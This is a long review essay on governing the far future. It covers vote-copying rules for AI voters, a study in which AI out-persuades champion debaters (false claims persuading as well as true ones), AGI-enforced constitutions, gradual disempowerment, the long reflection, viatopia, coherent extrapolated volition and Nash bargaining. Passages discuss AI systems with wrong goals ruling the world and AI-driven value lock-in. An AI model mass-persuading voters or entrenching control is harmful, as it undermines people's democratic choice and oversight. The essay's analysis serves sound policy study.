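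Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept if humans could copy themselves. Voters would probably not let elections depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They might require anyone who made copies to split one vote with the copies. A person with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy, so nobody could gain votes by copying. But after thirty years of separate lives the copies might disagree about everything, and each would still have only a thousandth of a vote. Under this rule, AI systems made by a company would have no vote, because the company has none to share.

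Goldstein and Salib list several other rules, each of which leaves a gap.

| Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exclude AIs designed to do a particular human's bidding | A maker could build AIs that sincerely share his views and take orders from nobody |
| Cap the AIs' combined share of the vote | Whoever makes the most AIs still controls most of that share |
| Limit AI reproduction | Authorities would have to monitor every computer able to run a digital mind |
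| Require random variation in new AIs' political views | Someone has to choose the range, and a slight tilt is enough to win |
| Give every new AI basic liberal values | Someone has to define those values, and every new AI would inherit any mistake |

A cap on AIs' combined share of the vote limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If AIs together had 10 per cent of the vote and one company had made nearly all of them, that company's side would need only about 44 per cent of the human vote to win. A cap could also be very unfair to the AIs. If there were 99 AIs for every human, the same 10 per cent cap would make one human vote count for as much as 891 AI votes. Random variation in the AIs' views is easy to overcome by making more AIs. If only 51 per cent of new AIs agreed with their maker, ten billion of them would still give the maker's side a lead of 200 million votes.

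In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, people must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds. Regulation would mean inspecting privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. They also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies. This would weaken the incentive to make them but penalise the copies for something their maker did.

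In a worldwide vote, a single uncooperative government could create enough AI voters to outvote everyone else. Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules in a constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. They think all sides should prefer such rules if gaming the vote would be costly and its outcome uncertain. That is plausible only before anyone has a large bloc of AI voters, because a side that already had one could use it to vote the rules down.

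### Champion debaters against a chatbot

AI could also change the result of a vote by persuading existing voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

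| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

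The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

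False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This weakens the argument that large electorates find the truth, because voters could follow whichever side produces more claims. If most voters also talked to the same few AI systems, they would pick up the same mistakes.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

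Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

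Persuasion that fades is less worrying in ordinary elections, because voters get another chance. In an irreversible vote, people need to stay persuaded only until the polls close. Holding two votes a year apart would give some protection against a last-minute campaign, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations with an AI would make the persuasion last.

The share of initial opponents won over was 16.5 percentage points higher with AI than with human persuaders. Suppose 52 per cent of five billion voters oppose a plan, and its supporters use AI instead of human canvassers to talk to a quarter of those opponents just before the vote. By a rough calculation, the same advantage would gain them about 2 points, enough to win narrowly. Human canvassers would need about 19 million working days for those 650 million conversations, while an AI campaign would mainly need computing power.

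But the calculation assumes that a quarter of opponents would sit through the conversation. The participants had volunteered and were earning about £12 an hour, whereas many people would ignore the messages. Others would give more weight to a friend or a priest. The participants also spoke fluent English, talked to strangers and discussed British policy, so the results may not carry over to a farmer in Malawi deciding what should happen to other galaxies. The opposing side could use AI too.

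If both sides had equally persuasive AI, their advantages might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, because they could decide which positions it will argue for. Those companies would have a conflict of interest in a worldwide vote on who should control AI. A committee would not necessarily be safer, because a campaign could spend weeks on each member of a body as small as Chile's first constitutional convention, which had 155 members.

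### How an AGI could enforce a constitution

Forethought and *AGI and Lock-in* describe how a group with AGI could make a constitution last. The plan starts with two steps.

1. The founders build an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. They can discuss thousands of difficult cases with it, so it can preserve far more of their intentions than a written text.
2. They give it power. It might run the country itself, or they might build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in unclear cases and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
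The stored copies and periodic reloading described earlier would then protect the AGI. Reloading matters because the AGI systems in daily use have to keep learning, which might change their goals. MacAskill compares it to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

Copying protects information very well, but only against random damage. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage before the next repair, the chance that most are damaged is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and less than 1 in 2 billion with eleven. But if the founders misunderstood the AGI they built, every copy would have the same fault, and a majority vote among the copies would not correct it.

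For new situations, which are harder to handle, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting several fresh copies of an AI system, explaining the situation to each in a different way and letting them discuss it. If an argument kept causing disagreement among the copies, a cautious institution could prevent its AI systems from encountering that argument again. It could also halt progress in philosophy altogether. An incoherent constitution could then survive because nobody was allowed to examine it.

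Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storing information and defending the institution solid, but they are less sure that its AI systems would adopt the intended goals and keep them. They think the founders' task would be easier than controlling AI in general, because AGI of roughly human ability would be enough and a dominant power could ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. If nobody learns to control AI systems' goals, they expect systems with the wrong goals to end up ruling the world, in which case ordinary politics would probably not survive either.

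Each generation's power has also been limited because its members die and their children disagree with them. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove both limits. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Digital minds need not age, and AGI might also help biological people stop ageing.

Rulers who didn't live forever could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. People could also alter themselves, and a religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt.

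Regular elections could become useless as a safeguard if people can design future voters. Suppose a constitution requires a new vote on its main principles every twenty years. If each generation designs the next to share its opinions, the hundredth vote will have the same result as the first, even without a dictator or fraud. A promise to let later generations decide therefore means little without some limit on how far people may choose their successors' opinions.

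### Does anyone have that much power?

Goldstein and Salib object that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority, and that no such institution has ever existed. They think the important question is how one could emerge, which depends more on politics than on technology. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights make it harder for one group to become dominant. They also see no clear reason why many independent groups would agree to hand over so much power.

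The historical point is a good reason to doubt that such an institution is likely. It is weaker evidence that one is infeasible, because no past government had AGI, and Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that one is feasible. They also think values might stabilise without one if people stopped ageing, technology stopped changing and AI could serve any set of values equally well.

MacAskill's version could start without a world government. One country could enforce a permanent constitution within its own borders, and the effects could last as long as that country kept a share of world power. An AI-enforced treaty also wouldn't require either country to dominate the other, but the mutual inspections would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work inside.

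Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and legislation already let people make commitments of different strengths and lengths, so it is unclear why anyone would prefer an AI-backed deal. This is convincing within a country that has working courts, but less so between rival nuclear powers, because no court can force either of them to keep its word. If governments ever adopt permanent AI enforcement, it may well be in a treaty to prevent a war.

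### Governments that don't need workers

Even without an AI-enforced constitution, a government might lose its reasons to carry out the result of a vote. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Goldstein and Salib discuss at length, that people could lose influence over both governments and markets without anyone seizing power. If AI outperforms people at most tasks, governments could get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits and would have little incentive to represent their citizens. Redistribution could keep people from starving, but AI systems would still make a growing share of economic decisions, and markets might increasingly serve AI-driven activities instead of people.

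Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from wage taxes. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to listen. If wage taxes brought in only 4 per cent, the same strike would cost it 2 per cent, and it could wait for the strikers to give up.

Goldstein and Salib answer that voters don't want to starve and would demand large transfers. The recipients would still be the main customers, so companies would still have to make what they wanted. They also argue that Kulveit and colleagues misapply research on "rentier states", such as the oil states of the Gulf. The economist Hazem Beblawi used that term for states that live on income from abroad that few of their people help to earn. Goldstein and Salib say that taxes on AI would instead come from production at home, and that owners who shut down their systems or refused to pay would hurt the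 government just as strikers do now. They mention Norway, whose government still responds to its citizens despite the country's great oil wealth.

Goldstein and Salib add that people may not lose their jobs entirely. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, people could find well-paid work if AI systems always had something more valuable to do. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this could fail, for instance if AI systems competed with people for scarce resources that people need to live.

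Norway is only partly reassuring, because it was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff the hospitals and the army. Its example shows that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, but doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

Two of Goldstein and Salib's answers are also hard to reconcile. They say that AI owners could put pressure on the state by stopping production, and that if one company owned all the AI, voters could easily have the state take it over. But if the state can easily take over the machines, the owners' threat to switch them off is weak. A government cannot seize a workforce's willingness to work in the same way. If the owners' threat is effective, it gives power to the owners, who may be very few.

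Ordinary citizens would then depend mainly on elections. Goldstein and Salib assume that leaders must win a majority to stay in office, whereas the fear behind gradual disempowerment is that leaders might no longer need to hold genuine elections. They mention two things that could still restrain such leaders, though both would be dangerous in other ways. New technology might put powerful weapons within ordinary citizens' reach, and AI agents might have goals that conflict with their rulers'.

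If the governments or companies that owned the AI no longer needed anyone else, they could ignore a worldwide vote, which could then fail as partial voting did in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues. This is also a reason not to wait too long before settling who controls what, since later voters may know more but have less power to enforce their decision.

### How long a treaty takes

Rules about copied voters or AI police would have to be in place before the technology is widespread. In the discussion of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, two commenters disagreed about how long governance takes, partly because they counted different things. Rob Bensinger's estimate of fifty years included living through disasters caused by human-level AI, correcting failed responses, and building agreement first among researchers and then among governments. The other commenter's examples,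 the Biological Weapons Convention and New START, covered little more than the negotiations.

The commenter's own account of nuclear arms control suggests a longer period, of about twelve years. Strategists developed the main ideas around 1960, but the United States and the Soviet Union didn't reach an agreement based on them until 1972. The commenter thought the agreement might have come sooner if the Soviet Union had not invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, a day before talks were due to begin. Governments dealing with AI also may not have twelve years free of such disruptions.

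The two quick treaties also had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it. New START had inspections, but its negotiators could build on the earlier START I treaty, which had taken nine years to negotiate. Inspectors do not yet have a way to identify an AI system's goals that is as reliable as counting missiles.

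Governments have reached some agreements on AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, took about two years to negotiate and opened for signature in 2024, but it doesn't cover national defence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can impose rules. These agreements show that governments can act within a few years when they leave out the hardest questions.

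AI has become much more persuasive in about the time it can take to negotiate a treaty. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an AI system could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average. By 2026, about five years after the first study, AI was beating world champions in text conversations. The Biological Weapons Convention took nearly four years to get from Britain's proposal to signature. Bensinger expected a faster change in science. He pointed out that in the board game Go, less than a year passed between AI being unable to beat any professional and people being unable to beat the best AI. Neither case shows how quickly AI will come to dominate politics or war, but a negotiation that began only when the danger was obvious could easily finish too late.

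AI could also speed up the upheavals that governments are trying to prevent. A country that has a revolution or loses a war once every fifty years would do so every six months if AI made events move a hundred times faster. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need an extremely stable peace just to live out a normal lifespan in safety. Finnveden and his co-authors make a similar argument and add that most of the cost of such stability might come at the start. Once governments had paid for AI systems to keep the peace for eighty years, maintaining the same arrangements for eighty thousand years might cost little more.

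A worldwide emergency could therefore produce permanent rules that were meant to be temporary. Governments could reduce this risk by writing an end date for the rules into the goals of the AI systems that enforce them. If only the treaty had an end date, the systems might keep enforcing its rules after it expired.

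## Postponing the decision: the long reflection, viatopia and idealised choice

People could agree to decide about the far future later, under better conditions. Philosophers have proposed a long period of moral debate, called the long reflection, and a looser idea called viatopia, a society that is well placed to work out where it should go. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they had thought for longer. Postponing the decision keeps options open, but somebody still has to start the process, enforce its rules and decide when it is over.

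### Ten billion people, ten thousand years

Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a very low level, which he calls existential security. It would then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards start creating it. Ord called the middle phase the long reflection. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* gives a range of suggested lengths, from "centuries (or more)" to millions of years.

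MacAskill described the idea in two 2018 interviews, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces at length. He imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, with much better technology and knowledge than people have today. In the meantime, they would do only what seems good on almost any moral view, such as learning more about the world and becoming better at empathising with others. They would not settle other stars or commit civilisation to any one plan. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Some galaxies move beyond reach every year as the universe expands, but Ord points out that the share lost each year is small.

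AI systems would contribute arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but MacAskill wanted people to make the judgments. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. He hoped that people with so much time and knowledge would eventually agree. If they didn't, they could compromise, perhaps by devoting part of the universe to art and ordinary human flourishing and another part to pure bliss. He said much more work was needed on how to organise the debate.

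Soares proposes the same order in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. Whoever used AGI to end the emergency would make no lasting decisions about the future in the meantime, and would then leave those decisions to a process that allows for moral growth. Soares prefers a short reflection to a long one if a short one is enough, and thinks it might take little time if AI systems or uploaded humans (people whose minds run on computers) did much of the thinking. He says much less about the process itself, but expects that people making the best attempts to design one will reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had decades ago.

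### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) recommends a broader goal called "viatopia", an intermediate society that is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager's education, which is useful even before she knows what she wants to do with her life. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but he no longer assumes that reflection must take a long time, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking in a few years.

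His formal definition counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Such an outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today by a highly intelligent and well-informed observer. Suppose it is worth 100 points. A society with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 54, so it qualifies. If the bad future were worth −20 instead, the expected value would be 46 and the society would not qualify. An outcome includes the whole history that leads to it, so people who object to benevolent dictators can count a dictatorship as a bad outcome even if it produces a pleasant world.

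MacAskill doesn't say who would govern a viatopia. He gives a provisional list of what it might need, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It should also keep a wide variety of futures possible, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

Two readers of the essay questioned whether this gives people enough guidance. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so nobody knows how to build a society in which the better ones win. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's education example partly answers Mathers, because people who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that a nuclear war would make it harder to reach. But Mathers also noticed that the list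 leaves out concentrated power and wealth. This gap is serious because a rich and peaceful oligarchy could have many of the listed features and be very hard to overturn.

Goldstein and Salib test the threshold by comparing two strategies. In the first, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This strategy has a 20 per cent chance of success and, if it succeeds, eventually produces a society worth 50 per cent of the physically possible maximum. The second strategy keeps markets and democracy, and is certain to produce a society worth 45 per cent of that maximum.

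- Seizing power: 0.2 × 50 = 10
- Keeping democracy: 1 × 45 = 45

In the first figure, a failed coup is worth nothing, although it could easily be worse than nothing. Even on that assumption, the coup would need a 90 per cent chance of success to match the other strategy. But only the coup has any chance of producing a viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which strategy follows from MacAskill's view. They themselves would choose the institutions with the highest expected value.

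Their example is a good reason not to aim at crossing the threshold for its own sake. It is less damaging to MacAskill's definition, because MacAskill defines what counts as a viatopia without telling anyone to maximise the chance of reaching one. Goldstein and Salib also measure value against the physical maximum, whereas MacAskill measures it against the best feasible outcome, which could be lower. If the best feasible outcome were worth 80 per cent of the physical maximum, a society would need only 40 per cent of that maximum to qualify, and the democratic society would be a viatopia after all.

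### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed having an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where those wishes coincided.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A and his volition is box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified by the murder if he became the person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

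The AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicted that people in the distant future would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. It might stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes were too unpredictable, it would leave the matter open or shut itself down. Yudkowsky already had doubts about some of these rules as he wrote, and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

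The programmers would choose the AI's starting method, which would include everyone alive at the time. Before making the launch final, they could switch the AI off or appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If they didn't like the outcome, they could try a different method, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, because programmers who looked through sixteen outcomes would in effect be choosing the future themselves.

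He accepted that the result could be terrible. If 80 per cent of people turned out to be selfish even in this idealised form, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He also guessed that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

The four proposals can be compared as follows:

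| Proposal | Who runs it | What people must not do meanwhile | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Undecided, though people make the judgments | Settle other stars or lock in values | People agree, or compromise if they can't |
| Viatopia | No particular body | Close off many good futures | No set end; society steers itself towards a near-best future |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI, after programmers start it | Adjust the running AI to suit themselves | The AI gives way to whatever system people's idealised wishes favour, perhaps direct voting |
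| Soares's proposal | Whoever ends the emergency, then a later process | Make lasting decisions during the emergency | Left to the later process |

### Could anyone enforce the wait?

The economist Robin Hanson objects that ordinary life is full of irreversible change that nobody chose. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021; quoted at length in Schubert, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, 2021), he argues that many small choices are correlated and add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He says that preventing this for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough that the body exercising it should be called a world government. People would also grow used to a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the regime might last forever.

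One commenter on Schubert's post replied that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another answered that, with unlimited resources, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. Ships that leave for other galaxies too fast for anyone to catch are one clear exception. A third commenter thought governments could never ban treatments that let people live beyond 120, because too many people would want them, but might delay expensive technologies that offer individuals little. Settling other galaxies would offer individuals little and be expensive, at least until launches become cheap.

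A ban limited to such launches would need worldwide inspections but not control over medicine, work or family life, so it would avoid much of Hanson's objection. However, it would not stop people's values from changing in the meantime, and the people making the decision a thousand years later might be no wiser than people today.

Goldstein and Salib argue that reflection would have to stop economic growth, because growth is a source of change. If output grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be about 370 times larger in 200 years (they write 360), so people who wanted to spend 200 years preparing for such a change would first have to prevent it. This is a strong objection to a general pause lasting a few centuries. It matters less for the longest proposals, because growth can't continue at that rate for 10,000 years anyway. Such growth would multiply output by about 10¹²⁸, while the observable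 universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Stopping growth might also make people worse at reflecting. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restrictions on physical progress could undermine rationality and moral progress. One possible reason is that technology influences morals, so a society that stopped economic change might also stop moral change. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, mention the possibility that liberal and egalitarian views spread because they suited industrial and post-industrial economies.

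Felix Stocker doubts that humanity could begin the long reflection without first making decisions it wanted to postpone. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), he argues that ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, which people would have to create before they had reflected on whether they wanted it. The same problem arises if they enhance their own intelligence to prepare for the debate.

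Stocker also thinks the pause would be unstable. About 500 generations would have to give up gains for people more distant from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Whoever broke the pause first might win the galaxy, and the more people expected somebody to break it, the less reason they would have to keep waiting. If the chance of somebody breaking it were 0.1 per cent a year, the pause would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. He concludes that stopping people from breaking it would take authoritarian institutions.

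A very fast reflection would avoid most of these problems. Stocker cites an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computations, which a computer the size of a planet could repeat in a millionth of a second. But he argues that people might still make disastrous choices while building the computer. He also doubts that more computation would settle moral questions, because philosophers draw on the society they live in and may be blind to its faults. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery in a society that depended on it.

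Goldstein and Salib add that somebody would have to decide what to do with the computer's conclusions if most people rejected them. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal. If the AI could only argue its case like anyone else, it might not persuade them, and the reflection would change little. MacAskill preferred persuasion in 2018. Persuasion is safer but much slower, since billions of people would need time to consider the arguments.

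These objections mostly concern what would happen once people had agreed to wait. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks that if careful, modest and compassionate people control the future, they have probably avoided most bad outcomes already. He is more worried that something will pass a point of no return before such people are in charge, and a plan for what they should do afterwards does little to prevent that.

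### Would longer thought bring agreement?

The long reflection has a natural end if people eventually agree, and coherent extrapolated volition depends on people's idealised wishes having much in common. Soares is especially optimistic and guesses that an AI acting on his own extrapolated wishes would do almost the same as one acting on everyone's, perhaps because his wishes would lead it to consult everyone anyway.

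Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their essay for Forethought that reflection may well make people's moral views diverge. Most people today want health, wealth and freedom, partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only people getting what they want can both support curing diseases. Once technology had removed obstacles like disease, the first might want to put everyone in a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second could regard as a terrible waste. People who have done little moral reflection may hold similar views simply because they haven't reflected enough to diverge, just as two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

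Better information would still settle some disputes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI could help them find out who is right. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many people to choose AI advisers that share their outlook, just as politicians now choose like-minded advisers. Others may reject whatever their wiser selves would recommend. A man might still want to buy his partner a birthday present, even if he suspects that after many years of ethical reflection he would no longer put her interests above a stranger's.

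Their argument also depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, longer reflection could help people discover them, but the truth might seem so strange that few people would want to act on it. Some philosophers think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must have some motive to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning uncomfortable moral truths. Otherwise, they might accept the truth but not act on it, as many do when they decide they ought to give more to charity.

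If there are no moral facts, there is less reason to expect agreement. Each person would have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to let their views change. Different choices could lead to different conclusions even if nobody made a mistake. Two people who both decided to create as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them. If there were thirty such questions and they had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would have about a 4 per cent chance of agreeing on all thirty.

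Nobody has tested any of this, and the analogy with walking assumes that people set off in different directions. If reasons or shared human feelings lead people towards the same views, more reflection could bring them closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill respond that past moral progress is weak evidence that this happens, because people with modern values will see history as moving in the right direction. Both possibilities remain open, so it would be unwise to design a process that can end only in agreement. Groups that remained divided could still trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill place more of their hope in that.

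### Somebody has to choose the process

Postponement reduces what people have to decide now. A committee that banned intergalactic launches for a century would not need a view on digital minds or on how to share out the galaxies. People with opposed values may also find it easier to agree on a process than on a result. Yudkowsky says that if terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to get it right, he would advise them to consult what all humanity would wish for if people were wiser. He thinks they would give him the same advice.

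This works only as long as each side thinks that reflection will favour it, or doesn't know whether it will. A church that expected its members to lose their faith after a thousand years of debate would have good reason to oppose the debate, or to demand that its doctrines be exempt. Who takes part also matters. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision. He acknowledges that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

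A small body would probably make several of these choices. In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers pick the starting method, and he suggests that they might vote on whether to shut the AI down. Under Ord's plan, somebody would have to judge when the risk of catastrophe was low enough to begin the reflection. Soares would leave the first steps to whoever ends the emergency. These groups would be committees even if they never discussed what the future should look like, and they could suffer from hidden profiles and conflicting aims.

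Deciding when to end a long reflection may be the hardest choice. If ending it required near-unanimity, a small minority could prolong it indefinitely, as Hanson fears. If a simple majority were enough, a brief change of mood could be enough to launch the ships. Suppose people voted once a century and had a 5 per cent chance each time of choosing to launch. The chance that they would wait the full 10,000 years would be only about 0.6 per cent, because a single vote to launch would be final, however many times they had voted to wait. A fixed end date would avoid repeated votes on when to stop, but if people still disagreed when it arrived, they would need a decision rule, which they would have to choose before the reflection began or argue about at the end.

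## Dividing the future by bargaining and trade

Suppose two groups have to share 100 galaxies. The larger group has 80 members, who want one galaxy to live in and have no use for a second. The smaller group has 20 members, who want to create as many happy beings as possible and value every galaxy equally.

| Method | Larger group gets | Smaller group gets | Share of its wishes the larger group achieves | Share of its wishes the smaller group achieves |
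|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Split by numbers | 80 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1 | 99 | 100% | 99% |

Under majority rule, the larger group can take every galaxy, even though it has no use for 99 of them. This doesn't account for how much each side has at stake, and neither does a majority ban on something that only a minority values. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to group size still leaves 79 with people who don't want them.

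### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect to get from a negotiation. His answer was the agreement that maximises the product of their gains:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is how well each group does under the agreement, and *d* is how well it would do if the talks failed. Suppose failure would leave both groups with nothing. If the larger group gets *x* galaxies, the product is *x*(100 − *x*) when *x* is at most 1, and it rises with *x*. Beyond 1, the larger group gains nothing more, so the product is 100 − *x*, which falls as *x* rises. The best division therefore gives the larger group 1 galaxy and the smaller group 99.

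Nash showed that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No other available agreement would make both sides better off.
- Removing options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Measuring either side's welfare on a different scale changes nothing.

The last condition means that a group can't get more by claiming that every galaxy matters ten times as much to it, and that the solution doesn't necessarily maximise the total gain. In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product of their gains would fall from 60 to 56.

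Other reasonable conditions lead to other divisions. Suppose the larger group has some use for extra galaxies after all, so that its first is worth 100 points and each further one is worth 1 point. The Nash solution still gives it 1 galaxy and the smaller group 99. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions, and their solution gives each side the same percentage of the most points it could get. The larger group would then get about 33 galaxies and the smaller about 67.

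The outcome also depends on when the groups bargain. If the larger group already had its first galaxy before the talks, both groups would value each of the other 99 at one point, and the Nash solution would divide them equally. The larger group would then have 50.5 galaxies instead of 1. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people who would be easy to satisfy now may be much harder to satisfy once they are rich. The larger group could also get almost as many galaxies by pretending from the start that it valued them all equally. Nash's model rules this out by assuming that each side knows the other's preferences.

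The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose both groups value every galaxy equally, and without an agreement they would fight, leaving the larger group with 40 galaxies, the smaller with 10 and the rest destroyed. An agreement saves the other 50, which they share equally, so the larger group gets 65 and the smaller 35. If failure would instead leave both with nothing, each would get 50. If the law gave everything to the majority when talks failed, the larger group would have nothing to gain from an agreement.

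Nash's method gives each bargainer equal weight, however many people each represents. If a group of 80 people and a group of 20 both value every galaxy equally and would get nothing without a deal, the two groups divide the galaxies 50–50. Multiplying together the gains of all 100 people, instead of the gains of the two groups, would give an 80–20 split. So someone has to decide who counts as a bargainer before applying the formula. People who are not yet born can't walk away from the talks, so they benefit only if a bargainer cares about them.

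### Trading across moral views

People can also start from a fixed division and then trade. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about more, and both think the result is better.

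Even opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could agree to give the $2,000 instead to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

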